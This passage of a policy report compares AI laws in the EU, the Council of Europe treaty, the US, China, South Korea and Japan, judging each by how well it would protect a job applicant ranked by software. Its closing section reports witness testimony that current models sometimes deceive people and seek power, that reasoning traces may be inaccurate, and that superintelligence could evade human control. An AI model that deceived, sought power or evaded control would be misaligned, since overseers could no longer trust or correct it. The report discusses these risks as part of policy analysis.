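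Article 86 would also give her a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the specific British right, this applies even when software did not make the decision alone, so she could use it if a manager had read the top 50 CVs and chosen the shortlist. If the supermarket replied that the software gave her a low score for lack of recent experience, she would have good reason to suspect indirect sex discrimination.

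She could also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. Unlike a British employment tribunal, the authority could order the developer to fix or withdraw the software, which would protect applicants at every company that uses it. However, the Act only requires the authority to take her complaint into account in its work, and does not guarantee her a decision on her own case.

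The explanation would not show her how many other women the software had rejected. National equality bodies can obtain documents about high-risk systems, and under the amended Article 77 they do this through the market surveillance authority. If one took an interest in her case, it could ask for the developer's bias tests. These would help her considerably, but she could not make the equality body ask for them.

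She would have to rely on other laws for compensation. Under EU equality law, if she proves facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. In Meister (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to information about whom the employer had hired, but that a court could consider a refusal to give any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination. This is somewhat better for applicants than the British position after Efobi, but she still wouldn't have the figures.

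The European Commission proposed a law in 2022 to make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's behaviour. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, provide compensation for injury, property damage and lost data, but not for losing a job opportunity.

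### The five questions

As written, the Act does well at extending duties to developers. Most fall on the company that builds a high-risk system, with separate duties for the model's developer and the deployer. The Act also does well at requiring that people be told when an organisation is using AI on them.

The Act does badly on testing before release. The committee would want a regulator to approve ranking software before it is sold, but under the Act a regulator can take harmful software off the market without having had the chance to approve it first. Applicants can get an explanation and make a complaint, but the Act itself does not entitle them to money. No single body is responsible for everything, since the AI Office shares the work with authorities in 27 countries. Malik and Solaiman (2025), in *Appraising the Institutional Framework of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)*,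 found overlapping roles and unclear mandates among the main institutions.

Someone rejected in December 2026 has less protection. The Act does not yet require the developer to check the ranking software for bias, or the supermarket to tell her about it. Article 86 has applied since August, but only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027. A company could reasonably argue that she has no right to an explanation under the Act until then. If the supermarket used an older product, Article 111(2) appears to remove her rights to be told about the software and to get an explanation even after that date, because it exempts deployers as well as developers.

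Sobel spoke of a "current" approach to AI, so the delay supports his description. Other laws, including data protection and equality law, also protect EU applicants, and it would be unfair to judge Europe by one statute. But most of those laws have close equivalents in Britain, and the Commission accepts that they are not enough. Sobel's description of Europe was accurate when he gave it, at least on recruitment, but less accurate on emotion recognition at work, which the EU had already banned for most purposes.

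### The case that it is the best protection available

Supporters can accept most of this and still think the Act is a great improvement. The European Commission argues that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was treated unfairly, for example when applying for a job or benefits. The Act requires companies to keep evidence before anyone complains, so that when a dispute arises there should be logs, test results and a named company responsible for them.

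The delayed rules have not been repealed, and the Omnibus added protection as well as removing it. Besides the ban on intimate images and the AI Office's new powers, Article 4a lets more companies use sensitive data, such as people's race, under strict safeguards to detect and correct bias. Without data on applicants' race, a developer will struggle to find out whether its software treats racial groups differently. The article permits deployers, and developers of systems that are not high-risk, to do such testing but does not require it.

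This is a good argument for preferring the Act to no AI law, but it doesn't prove that the Act is adequate, which Sobel denied.

### Self-assessment and exemptions

Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung published a more sceptical chapter, *The European Union's AI Act*, in February 2025, several months before Yeung began advising the committee. They argue that the law leaves crucial regulatory tasks to the companies that provide AI. In the abstract, they criticise the lack of "adequate oversight or redress mechanisms" and conclude that the Act "may deliver far less than it promises". Smuha was the main author of two of the central sections and Yeung of another, which draws heavily on a lecture she gave in 2022, before the EU had agreed the final text.

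Because Yeung is connected to both works, her chapter and Sobel's statement are not independent judgements on the Act. Her connection does not show that the committee adopted her view, and its one quoted comment on the Act is more favourable than hers.

Their concern about self-assessment is serious because discrimination is much harder to measure than most product defects. A laboratory can test whether a toy contains a part small enough to choke a child. But if ranking software shortlists men three times as often as women, someone has to decide whether this reflects unlawful bias or a legitimate job requirement, and Article 10 sets no figure. If a technical standard supplies one, the experts who write it will have made a decision about equality that would normally belong to legislators and judges. Otherwise, the developer will have to decide, despite its interest in selling the product.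 Malik and Solaiman similarly warn that the Act may inherit the limitations of product safety law.

The possibility of a large fine should make developers more honest, and officials could not practically inspect every product before release. But the authorities need some way of knowing which assessments to doubt. The Omnibus made it a little harder for outsiders to spot doubtful ones. A developer that decides its Annex III system is not high-risk must still enter it in a public database, but no longer has to summarise its reasons there. It must keep its full assessment, which regulators can ask to see. The European Union said the change made registration simpler and more proportionate.

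The Act also has broad exemptions. Under Article 2(3), it does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Police forces register many of their high-risk systems in a part of the database that the public can't see. In May 2025 a United Nations working group (2025) reported on how governments and companies buy and use AI. Sanchez-Graells writes in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* that the group drew attention to loopholes in the Act and found that states were largely using AI without adequate safeguards such as human rights impact assessments. Article 27 should improve this in EU countries, but not before December 2027.

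Consumer groups thought the Omnibus would make matters worse. When the Commission proposed it in November 2025, Agustín Reyna of the consumer group BEUC told Euronews that it was deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". That is hard to defend as a description of the whole law, because the final version gave the AI Office more power over the largest companies. It is a fairer criticism of the delay, which helps every developer of high-risk AI but doesn't help the people their systems assess.

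### The complaint that it is too burdensome

Vera Lúcia Raposo takes nearly the opposite view in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and could leave Europe without a competitive AI industry. In her view, the Omnibus postponed the deadline without fixing the Act's design. A developer that could not comply because a standard did not exist may still lack that standard at the new deadline. Standards meant to cover healthcare, policing and education may suit none of them well, and too few notified bodies can assess a product under several EU laws at once.

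The Omnibus did reduce some costs. Small and medium-sized firms can use simpler quality management procedures and submit simpler technical documents. Somewhat larger companies can also submit the simpler documents. Companies must now help their staff understand AI but do not have to guarantee a particular level of understanding. These changes would help the firm that makes the ranking software, but it would still have to interpret open-ended requirements about bias with little official guidance.

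Raposo also argues that complicated rules favour companies with enough money and lawyers to navigate them, and that rules nobody can apply consistently do not make rights any safer. The Good Lobby, a civil society organisation, worries that the same complexity may leave the people most affected by AI systems least able to challenge them. A rejected applicant would find it hard to work out whether a product launched before December 2027 had changed enough to give her a right to an explanation.

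Raposo's criticism is strongest on the technical requirements, because it is unreasonable to make a small firm prove compliance with standards that nobody has written. But the Omnibus also delayed duties that need no technical standard. A supermarket could add one sentence to its application form telling applicants that software ranks their CVs, and EU lawmakers could have let that duty start in August 2026 as planned.

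## The Council of Europe treaty and the laws of other countries

Rijo reports that the committee asked for an AI Bill giving full effect to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe (2026), the 46-country organisation responsible for the European Convention on Human Rights, describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. Britain signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it and so is not yet bound by it.

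### What the treaty requires

The treaty binds states and the European Union, not companies. The rejected job applicant could not sue the supermarket under it. She would benefit only if her government changed the law or enforced existing law better.

The Council of Europe's text (2024) contains seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, reliability, and safe innovation. David Leslie, who has advised the Council of Europe since 2021, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that these overlap heavily with the principles in the British government's 2023 white paper on AI. He said Britain had played a central role in developing them.

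Under Article 16, governments must have measures to identify and reduce risks to human rights throughout the AI lifecycle. These should include testing AI systems before first use "where appropriate", but a regulator doesn't have to approve the systems. Governments must also consider whether to ban uses that are incompatible with human rights, though each government decides which uses are incompatible.

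Leslie's team at the Alan Turing Institute led the writing of a companion method for assessing these risks. The assessor considers how serious the harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether it could be put right, and how likely it is. Harm from software that ranks job applicants would probably be hard to put right, because a woman who never learns why she was rejected can't get the decision corrected.

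Article 14, on remedies, is the treaty's most useful provision for her. It requires governments to ensure that people can get enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" an AI system. This would cover a shortlist that a manager chose from the software's top 50 CVs, even though the specific British right to an explanation may not.

But Article 14 requires remedies only to the extent that a country's other international obligations do, and only in ways that fit its legal system. Governments have to give affected people the information only "where appropriate and applicable". A reluctant government could argue that it had done enough by making companies keep records for a regulator.

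### Private companies and national security

The treaty is strictest on public authorities and on companies acting for them. For other private companies, governments must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each government must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty.

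The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record of the treaty's status, lists declarations by three signatories. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, and the European Union will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures.

Britain has not declared its choice. When Sir Desmond Swayne asked in February 2026 how the government would extend the treaty's obligations to the whole private sector, Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that whether it would do so was "still an open question". This matters more to the applicant than almost anything else in the treaty, because the supermarket, the software firm and the developer of the foundation model are all private companies.

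Louise Hooper suggested to the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government could write human rights requirements into its contracts with suppliers. These requirements would cover software that police forces and prisons buy, but not software that supermarkets use.

Governments do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. The treaty would cover a police force that scans shoppers' faces to find thieves, but a government could try to avoid its rules by presenting a similar operation as counter-terrorism.

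### How countries would monitor one another

Within two years of joining, each country must report on what it has done to apply the treaty, and it must report periodically after that. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the governments and the European Union. The conference can make recommendations, but it can't fine anyone or order a country to change its law. The treaty also gives individuals no right to complain to an international body. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, someone who has exhausted the British courts can complain to the court in Strasbourg.

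At home, each country must have one or more independent bodies to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources they need. This does not require a single AI regulator. Britain could still find the requirement hard to meet, because several regulators told the committee that a lack of resources was a bigger obstacle than a lack of powers, according to Computer Weekly.

### Ratification

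The treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026 the Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so the treaty still needed four more ratifications, including at least three from member states. After the fifth ratification, three months must pass, and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the following month. The earliest it could take effect was therefore February 2027.

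The United States and Japan have signed but not ratified. China and South Korea have not signed.

Narayan said in February that he saw "no significant obstacles" to British ratification, only an extensive programme of work. In June, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked when Britain would ratify. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, gave no date. She said the treaty was flexible, created no new human rights obligations and allowed regulation by sector.

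She was right that the treaty does not oblige Britain to pass an AI Act, since governments can comply through "legislative, administrative or other measures". But even without new human rights obligations, a country may still need to do more to protect existing rights. Lord Clement-Jones quoted the government's promise that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" after ratification, but ministers have not said which ones.

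ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), a summary of evidence from a European non-profit law organisation, urged prompt ratification of the Council of Europe treaty and a framework covering the public and private sectors. Ellen Lefley told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and the treaty were "not particularly compatible", and that the plan does not contain the phrase "human rights".

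The treaty leaves so much to governments that a bill could give it "full effect" and still fall well short of what the committee wants. A country that ratified the treaty would commit to protecting people, but the law it passed would determine whether they were protected.

### Five questions for other countries

In July 2025 the committee's draft terms of reference included the question of how Britain's plans compared with those of other jurisdictions "such as the European Union". At a hearing the same day, Peter Swallow, a Labour member, described a perception that the EU is more averse to risk than the United States, with Britain somewhere in the middle, and asked how Britain compared on human rights. Neither witness made the comparison. Ravi Naik praised the EU AI Act for giving regulators a statutory basis for working together, and Leslie described the Council of Europe's method for assessing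 risk.

At the same hearing, China was mentioned as America's rival in the race to build more powerful AI. Narayan later mentioned South Korea, but only as a country he had visited. This evidence is of very little help in judging whether Sobel was right about American, Chinese, South Korean or Japanese law, so the comparison here is based on the laws themselves.

The table gives the position in December 2026. It leaves out medical devices and vehicles, which many countries check before sale whether or not they contain AI.

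| Regime | Do developers have duties? | Can a regulator test and block before release? | Must people be told? | Can people get redress? | Is one body responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No general duty | Not for decisions about people | Mainly for credit and background checks | Yes for discrimination, but hard to prove | No |
| US state laws | Mainly the largest developers | No | In a few places | Partly | No |
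| China | Yes, for services to the public | Yes, for chatbots and similar services | Partly | Partly against companies, weak against the state | Partly |
| South Korea | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Japan | Only to cooperate | No | No general duty | Under general laws | For policy, not enforcement |
| EU | Partly, until December 2027 | Rarely | Partly, until December 2027 | Partly | No |
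| UK | Only under general laws | No | Mainly for fully automated decisions | Partly | No |

### The United States

Congress has passed no general AI law, and the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in the order he criticised Colorado's law by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the state laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

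In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, so a reader could dispute the entry on blocking systems before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in all but name. Hansard records that peers discussed the restrictions in the June debate. But export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy, and they would be no use against recruitment software that marks women down.

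America does best on redress. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from using methods, including software, that disproportionately exclude women or ethnic minorities without a good business reason. Claimants can also combine their cases more easily than in Britain. In May 2025 the judge in Derek Mobley's case against Workday let him pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned.

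The federal government is now less likely to help such claimants. In April 2025 the president told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that have unequal effects but no discriminatory intent. Biased software usually harms people in this way. They can still sue, but they must find out about the software and pay for the evidence themselves.

US state laws fall into two groups with little in common. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. The largest developers must publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), and will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report incidents within 72 hours.

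These laws are serious, but they address a different problem. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a foundation model led employers to reject 10,000 women unfairly, that harm would not meet the definition. Neither law requires anyone to tell those women about the software.

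The other group covers discriminatory decisions, and Colorado's law is the best known. As passed in 2024, it required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The legislature delayed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and offering human review. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

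She would be better protected in Illinois, where employers have had to give notice since January 2026 when they use AI in decisions such as recruitment. They must not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use postcodes as a proxy for race and other protected characteristics. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated recruitment systems for four years, so the shortlisting figures should still exist when someone sues.

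Illinois is probably the most promising American counterexample to Sobel's claim, at least for job applicants. However, no Illinois regulator can test recruitment software before employers use it, and most of the duties fall on employers.

Passing such a law also doesn't guarantee that employers will obey it. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found audits from only 18 of the 391 employers it checked. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders couldn't tell because the law let employers decide for themselves whether it covered them.

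### China

China has more binding rules on AI than most countries, though it has no single AI act. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, followed by rules on deepfakes and on generative AI in 2023. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content.

China also has the clearest "yes" in the table on testing before release. Before offering the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Official technical requirements list 31 risks to test for, including discrimination and content that violates "core socialist values". The approval process could stop a racist chatbot, but it also stops one that discusses the government's record too freely, so from a human rights perspective it is partly a cause of harm.

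The generative AI rules also do not apply to systems that companies do not offer to the public. Software that a supermarket uses internally to rank job applicants would generally not need the assessment.

The applicant has better protection under China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. If an automated decision has a major effect on her, she can demand an explanation and refuse to accept a decision made by software alone. If a company's handling of her data harms her, the company has to prove it was not at fault. On paper this is better for her than British law, under which she would usually have to prove more herself.

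Her rights against the state are much weaker. The law covers government bodies, but they do not have to notify people if doing so would impede their official duties. A breach usually leads to an order from a higher authority. Chinese courts operate under the leadership of the Communist Party and cannot strike down legislation. China signed the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but never ratified it.

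In Xinjiang, for example, police used an app that helped officials select people for investigation. Human Rights Watch (2019) analysed the app in *China's Algorithms of Repression* and identified 36 types of people whom the authorities regarded as suspicious, including some who had done nothing illegal. A country could have excellent rules for companies and still fail Sobel's test if its police can use AI in this way.

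### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Of the four countries' laws, it is the closest to the committee's model, because it covers many sectors in a single statute and imposes stricter duties on "high-impact" AI, including AI used in recruitment. Companies that supply high-impact systems must manage risks, arrange human oversight, keep documents and be able to explain results as far as technically possible.

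The "partly" for telling people is the disputable entry. The Act requires companies to notify users that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, but the user of ranking software is the supermarket that bought it. The applicant is what the Act separately calls an "affected person". The Act states as a general principle that affected persons should be able to get a meaningful explanation, but the specific duty to notify does not cover them. A supermarket that only uses the software, without supplying it to others, would not normally have any duties under the Act.

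Data protection law fills some of this gap. Since March 2024, South Koreans have been able to demand an explanation of a fully automated decision, and to refuse the decision if it significantly affects their rights. As in Britain, a supermarket could argue that these rights don't apply because a manager made the final choice.

The applicant with the career break would have a stronger discrimination claim in South Korea than in Britain. South Korea's equal employment law covers indirect sex discrimination and puts the burden of proof in disputes on the employer. She would still need some reason to suspect the software before making a claim.

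Enforcement of the AI Basic Act is light. The science ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct or stop a violation, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about £15,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea mostly meets the test of having one responsible body, but the ministry has mixed incentives because it also promotes the AI industry. The Act excludes AI used solely for defence or national security.

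### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, created an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national plan. Businesses must try to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and offer guidance, but the Act contains no penalties.

Supporters can argue that Japanese companies often follow official guidance, and that the government can publicly name those that don't. In January 2026, for example, the Cabinet Office asked X to stop Grok producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. The request might well work with a company that cares about its reputation in Japan, but the Act gave officials no way to punish a refusal.

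Japan's existing laws would not help the applicant much. Its data protection law gives her no specific right to an explanation of an automated decision. Its equal employment law prohibits indirect sex discrimination only for a short list of requirements, such as height, physical strength or willingness to relocate. A preference for continuous employment is not on the list. Sobel's claim is therefore easier to defend for Japan than for the other three countries, although the Japanese government would reply that it never intended the Act to provide this kind of protection.

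### Whether any law could meet the standard

If every country fails, the standard may be impossible to meet, because AI changes faster than legislatures do. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared the following year. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "static forms of regulation" might not suit what comes next. The committee itself wrote that "no report can keep pace with the accelerating change" AI is creating. If a law is fit for purpose only when it anticipates next year's models, Sobel's statement will always be true and will not help anyone choose between laws.

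However, most of the five questions depend little on what the technology can do. A supermarket can tell applicants that software ranks them, whether the software uses a simple formula or the latest foundation model. Leslie similarly told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that requirements for transparency and accountability apply to how people design and buy systems, so legislators do not have to regulate a particular type of AI.

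Some old laws have lasted well for this reason. America's Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets people see and correct reports that companies compile about them for lenders and employers. In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold, which makes AI recruitment software, arguing that its assessments of candidates were reports of this kind. Whether or not they win, the applicants could try to use the Act against machine learning even though Congress wrote it without foreseeing the technology.

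Naik, who appeared alongside Leslie, disagreed that accountability was easy to achieve. He said that regulators find it hard to act and that suing a private company can cost seven figures. These are good reasons to expect a law to fall short, but they concern money and expertise rather than the speed of technological change. A government could address these problems by funding regulators properly or making it cheaper to sue.

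The standard also seems attainable, because most of its parts already exist in other countries' laws. Illinois requires employers to give notice, South Korea puts duties on suppliers and the burden of proof on employers, and China assesses some systems before release. No country has combined these measures, and some would need changes first. For example, few democracies would want China's approval process without strict limits on what officials could consider. But no technical obstacle prevents a country from adopting all of them for recruitment software.

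The objection is much stronger for foundation models. Leslie said the largest generative systems learn from so much data that finding and removing all the bias in it is almost impossible. A stereotype may come from patterns across the whole dataset, so deleting any single document may not remove it. A law requiring developers to prove a foundation model free of bias would demand something nobody knows how to do.

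Testing a narrower system for a particular use is more practical. Leslie gave the example of a system that is 80% accurate overall, but 98% accurate for one group and 40% for another. A law can require developers to measure accuracy for each group without specifying how the system works, so the requirement would still make sense after the technology changed.

Rules can be fit for purpose even if things sometimes go wrong. Medicines regulators sometimes approve a drug that turns out to be dangerous, and people reasonably judge them on whether they tested it properly, noticed the harm and withdrew it. Sobel's call for proportionate rules suggests that he had a similar standard in mind. A country could use existing methods to meet that standard for software that ranks job applicants.

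## The AI law the committee proposes

The AI Bill the committee wants would combine measures that other countries have passed separately, including notice to the people affected, duties on developers and official checks before release. The committee has not drafted any clauses, but according to Rijo it would prefer Parliament to put broad principles in the Act and leave the detail to codes of practice, which officials can update faster than Parliament can pass new laws. Much of what the bill would do for the supermarket's job applicant therefore depends on documents that nobody has written yet.

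### Risk levels

A company's duties currently depend mostly on its sector and on whether it handles personal data. The bill would apply one scale of risk to AI in every sector, with stricter requirements for systems and models that could do more harm.

The scale matters a great deal because the Joint Committee on Human Rights describes AI so broadly, including everything "from email spam filters through to powerful tools for scientific discovery". Even the prison service's statistical model for estimating violence would probably count, so a public body could not easily avoid the law by returning to a cruder formula. But a law this wide would cover nearly every business in Britain, and it could only work if it imposed few or no duties on most of them.

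Ranking job applicants is clearly high-risk, unlike planning a party. A tool that plans shifts is harder to classify, since it might only annoy people, or it might keep giving the least popular hours to women who work part-time. If evidence of that appeared, a new code of practice could move shift planning into a higher risk category without waiting for Parliament. The drawback is that a small firm could build a product under light rules and then need official approval to keep selling it.

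### Uses the bill would ban

Rijo quotes the committee as wanting to prohibit the use of AI for "subliminal techniques, emotional inference or inappropriate use of profiling ...". The committee notes that UK law has no equivalent bans, and wants a public consultation to decide the exact list. In its press release, the committee more tentatively calls these "potential areas for action" and leaves out emotional inference.

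A subliminal technique influences people through something they don't consciously notice. For example, a gambling app might flash a picture of a jackpot for a few hundredths of a second. Few people would defend this, but it is harder to know what to do about an app that learns that a player bets more after midnight and sends him offers then. He sees the offer, so the technique isn't subliminal in the ordinary sense, but he doesn't know why it arrived when it did.

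Software that infers emotions guesses what people feel from their faces, voices or words. The supermarket might use it to score how enthusiastic candidates look in video interviews, which could count against a nervous candidate or an autistic one who avoids eye contact. The EU's ban covers workplaces and schools, with a few exceptions. The committee's phrase has no such limit, and taken literally it would stop some valuable uses. Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer AI, told the committee that some users form unhealthy emotional bonds with AI systems, which can lead to self-harm. A chatbot that notices a teenager sounds suicidal and suggests a helpline is inferring an emotion. A ban on inferring emotions in order to judge people, for instance in job interviews or police questioning, would still allow this.

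Biometric data is data about a person's body, such as the measurements that facial recognition software takes. The proposed ban on "inappropriate" profiling and biometrics leaves the consultation to settle the main dispute, which is over what counts as inappropriate. The wording doesn't settle whether prisons would have to stop profiling prisoners, or police stop scanning faces in public. A ban on building face databases from people's social media photographs, as Clearview AI did, would be fairly easy to write. Banning live facial recognition would be a much bigger decision, and the ministers running the consultation would belong to the same government as those responsible for the police.

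### Approval before sale or use

The committee's plan differs most clearly from the EU AI Act in its approval process. Nobody could provide or deploy a system "posing a high risk of causing harm to human rights" until a regulator had approved it. The firm that makes the ranking software would first have to submit its evidence to the regulator, which could refuse approval.

"Provide or deploy" could mean that both the software firm and its customers need approval. If 400 employers bought the ranking software, there would be 401 applications for one product. It would make more sense to approve the product once and rely on the employers' own duties after that. But an employer might be able to change the settings to give more weight to continuous employment, so the approval would have to specify which changes customers could make.

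Updates are a bigger problem. Suppose the developer of the foundation model releases a new version every three months, and approval takes four months. The software firm would always be selling either an old version with approval or a new one without it. Medicines regulators allow manufacturers to make some minor changes without a full new application, and a code of practice could allow the same for AI. But a change that looks minor to the developer might noticeably alter how the model ranks CVs, so the software firm should at least have to repeat its bias tests.

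### Duties for each company in the chain

The committee proposes a due diligence duty in response to large technology companies passing liability on to their customers. In its press release, the committee says each company should do whatever is "necessary to prevent an unacceptable risk to human rights" when it designs, develops or deploys AI. The requirements would depend on the company's role and how serious the risk is.

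In the supermarket example, the model's developer might have to test it for common biases and tell customers about any it finds. The software firm might have to check how its product ranks men and women with similar experience. The supermarket might have to compare the results for real applicants. It would then see, before anyone complained, that it had shortlisted 0.8% of the women and 2.5% of the men. This is probably the most useful thing the bill could do for the rejected applicant, because it doesn't depend on her suspecting anything.

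At least one developer, James Drayson, supports such duties. He runs Locai Labs, a small British company that adapts open-source models. When Baroness Kennedy asked whether developers of foundation models should have specific obligations to avoid risks to human rights, he told the committee, "Definitely." The chair noted that the other two witnesses seemed to agree.

One of them, Kay Firth-Butterfield, who advises companies on responsible AI, suggested a law similar to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. That Act would be a poor model for this part of the bill. It requires large companies to publish an annual statement on slavery in their supply chains, but a company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps. The committee wants companies to do the checks, and wants strong sanctions for those that damage human rights.

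A sanction would not compensate the applicant. Neither the committee's summary nor its press release proposes a new right to compensation, so she might still have to bring the same difficult discrimination claim. She would have better evidence if the supermarket had to keep records of its checks. Firth-Butterfield also suggested compulsory insurance for AI, which would help ensure that a company could pay if she won, provided insurers were willing to cover the risk.

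### Notice and automated decisions

Where AI can significantly affect people, the bill would create "an obligation to state when AI systems are being used" and to explain clearly what they are for. This would close a gap in current rules, which give people no general right to know when AI is used in a process that also involves a human. Transparency duties would also apply to every other company in the chain.

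A notice would also be cheap. Firth-Butterfield suggested printing "Your application will be reviewed by AI" on job application forms. Serban agreed that people need to know, but warned that they might accept the notices without reading them, as they do with cookie messages on websites. The notice also gives little real choice to someone who needs a job. It would be more useful after a rejection, when the applicant wants to know what happened, so employers should probably have to repeat it in the rejection email.

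She would also want to know why the software ranked her so low. Serban pointed out that large language models write out a trace of their reasoning as they work, and suggested that employers could show this to rejected candidates. He accepted that it "may or may not be accurate". A model that marks people down for career breaks might write that she lacked customer experience, and she could then spend her time disputing the wrong point.

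For automated decisions, the committee wants clearer law and stronger protections in the UK GDPR, so that a company can't avoid the safeguards by placing a human somewhere in the process. It does not specify in its press release whether Parliament should restore the general prohibition that applied until February 2026 or keep the current permission and tighten the conditions.

A stricter test might require a reviewer to read the application, have the power to change the result, and record a reason. At five minutes each, 3,000 applications would take one manager 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. Most employers would probably instead admit that software made the decision and provide the safeguards. That would still help the applicant, who would have a right to human review and to information about the software's logic. Like the rest of data protection law, this part of the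 plan would cover software that isn't AI.

### The ban on very powerful AI

The committee's most far-reaching proposal would prohibit "the development and provision of very powerful AI systems" that "risk causing widespread and very serious harm". The text, as Rijo quotes it, gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence as examples of such systems, and also mentions "the capacity to evade effective human control". AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

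Unlike the other proposed bans, which cover ways of using AI, this one would make it illegal to build a system, even if nobody ever used it. Yet the committee's summary and press release mention neither AGI nor superintelligence, and the report's section on prohibitions is about a page long, judging by the contents list.

Superintelligence belongs in a report on human rights because Article 2 of the European Convention protects the right to life, which requires governments to take reasonable precautions against dangerous activities. In Öneryıldız v Turkey (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach after methane exploded at a rubbish tip and killed 39 people who lived nearby. Experts had warned the authorities almost two years earlier. Those experts knew what methane does, but AI experts disagree about whether superintelligence would be disastrous and how soon anyone could build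 it.

Alex Sobel has separately proposed a similar ban. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that he introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September, the day before the committee agreed its report, to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Andy Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. Bills of this kind, which backbenchers introduce with a short speech, rarely become law without the government's help. The committee's wording goes further than Sobel's bill in one respect, because AGI is a much lower threshold than superintelligence.

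### What the witnesses said about superintelligence

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025 that Britain should ban "unrestricted general superintelligence" and work for an international ban. Sir Desmond Swayne asked him to rate his concern about superintelligence from one to ten, and Yampolskiy answered "Eleven." He said that no AI company had explained how it would control such a system, which would be as far beyond the cleverest people as people are beyond squirrels. Research could resume, he said, if someone found a way to control superintelligence indefinitely. He added that in the meantime companies could still make a great deal of money from AI for specific problems, such as predicting the structure of proteins.

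Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, put his concern at four or five. He was more sceptical that anyone would develop superintelligence but thought the committee should still listen to people who were more worried. When asked for two recommendations, he proposed creating a body that follows the newest models closely and makes policy quickly, and investing public money in useful AI such as tutoring. He thought the bad effects of AI were very hard to know in advance and said that trying to anticipate them all could make them worse.

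Mollick also gave a good reason to distrust confident forecasts. In 2022, some of the world's best forecasters put the chance of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. Two companies' systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. The forecasters could also be wrong about superintelligence, in either direction.

Serban's evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in January supports the concern more clearly than it supports the ban. He described today's models as "brittle black boxes" that sometimes deceive people and seek power, and said that they could have catastrophic consequences, including loss of life, if nobody checks them. Companies fix each fault as they find it, which he compared to patching a leaking roof of infinite size. He recommended regular audits by independent experts with full access to the model, its training data and the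 company's processes.

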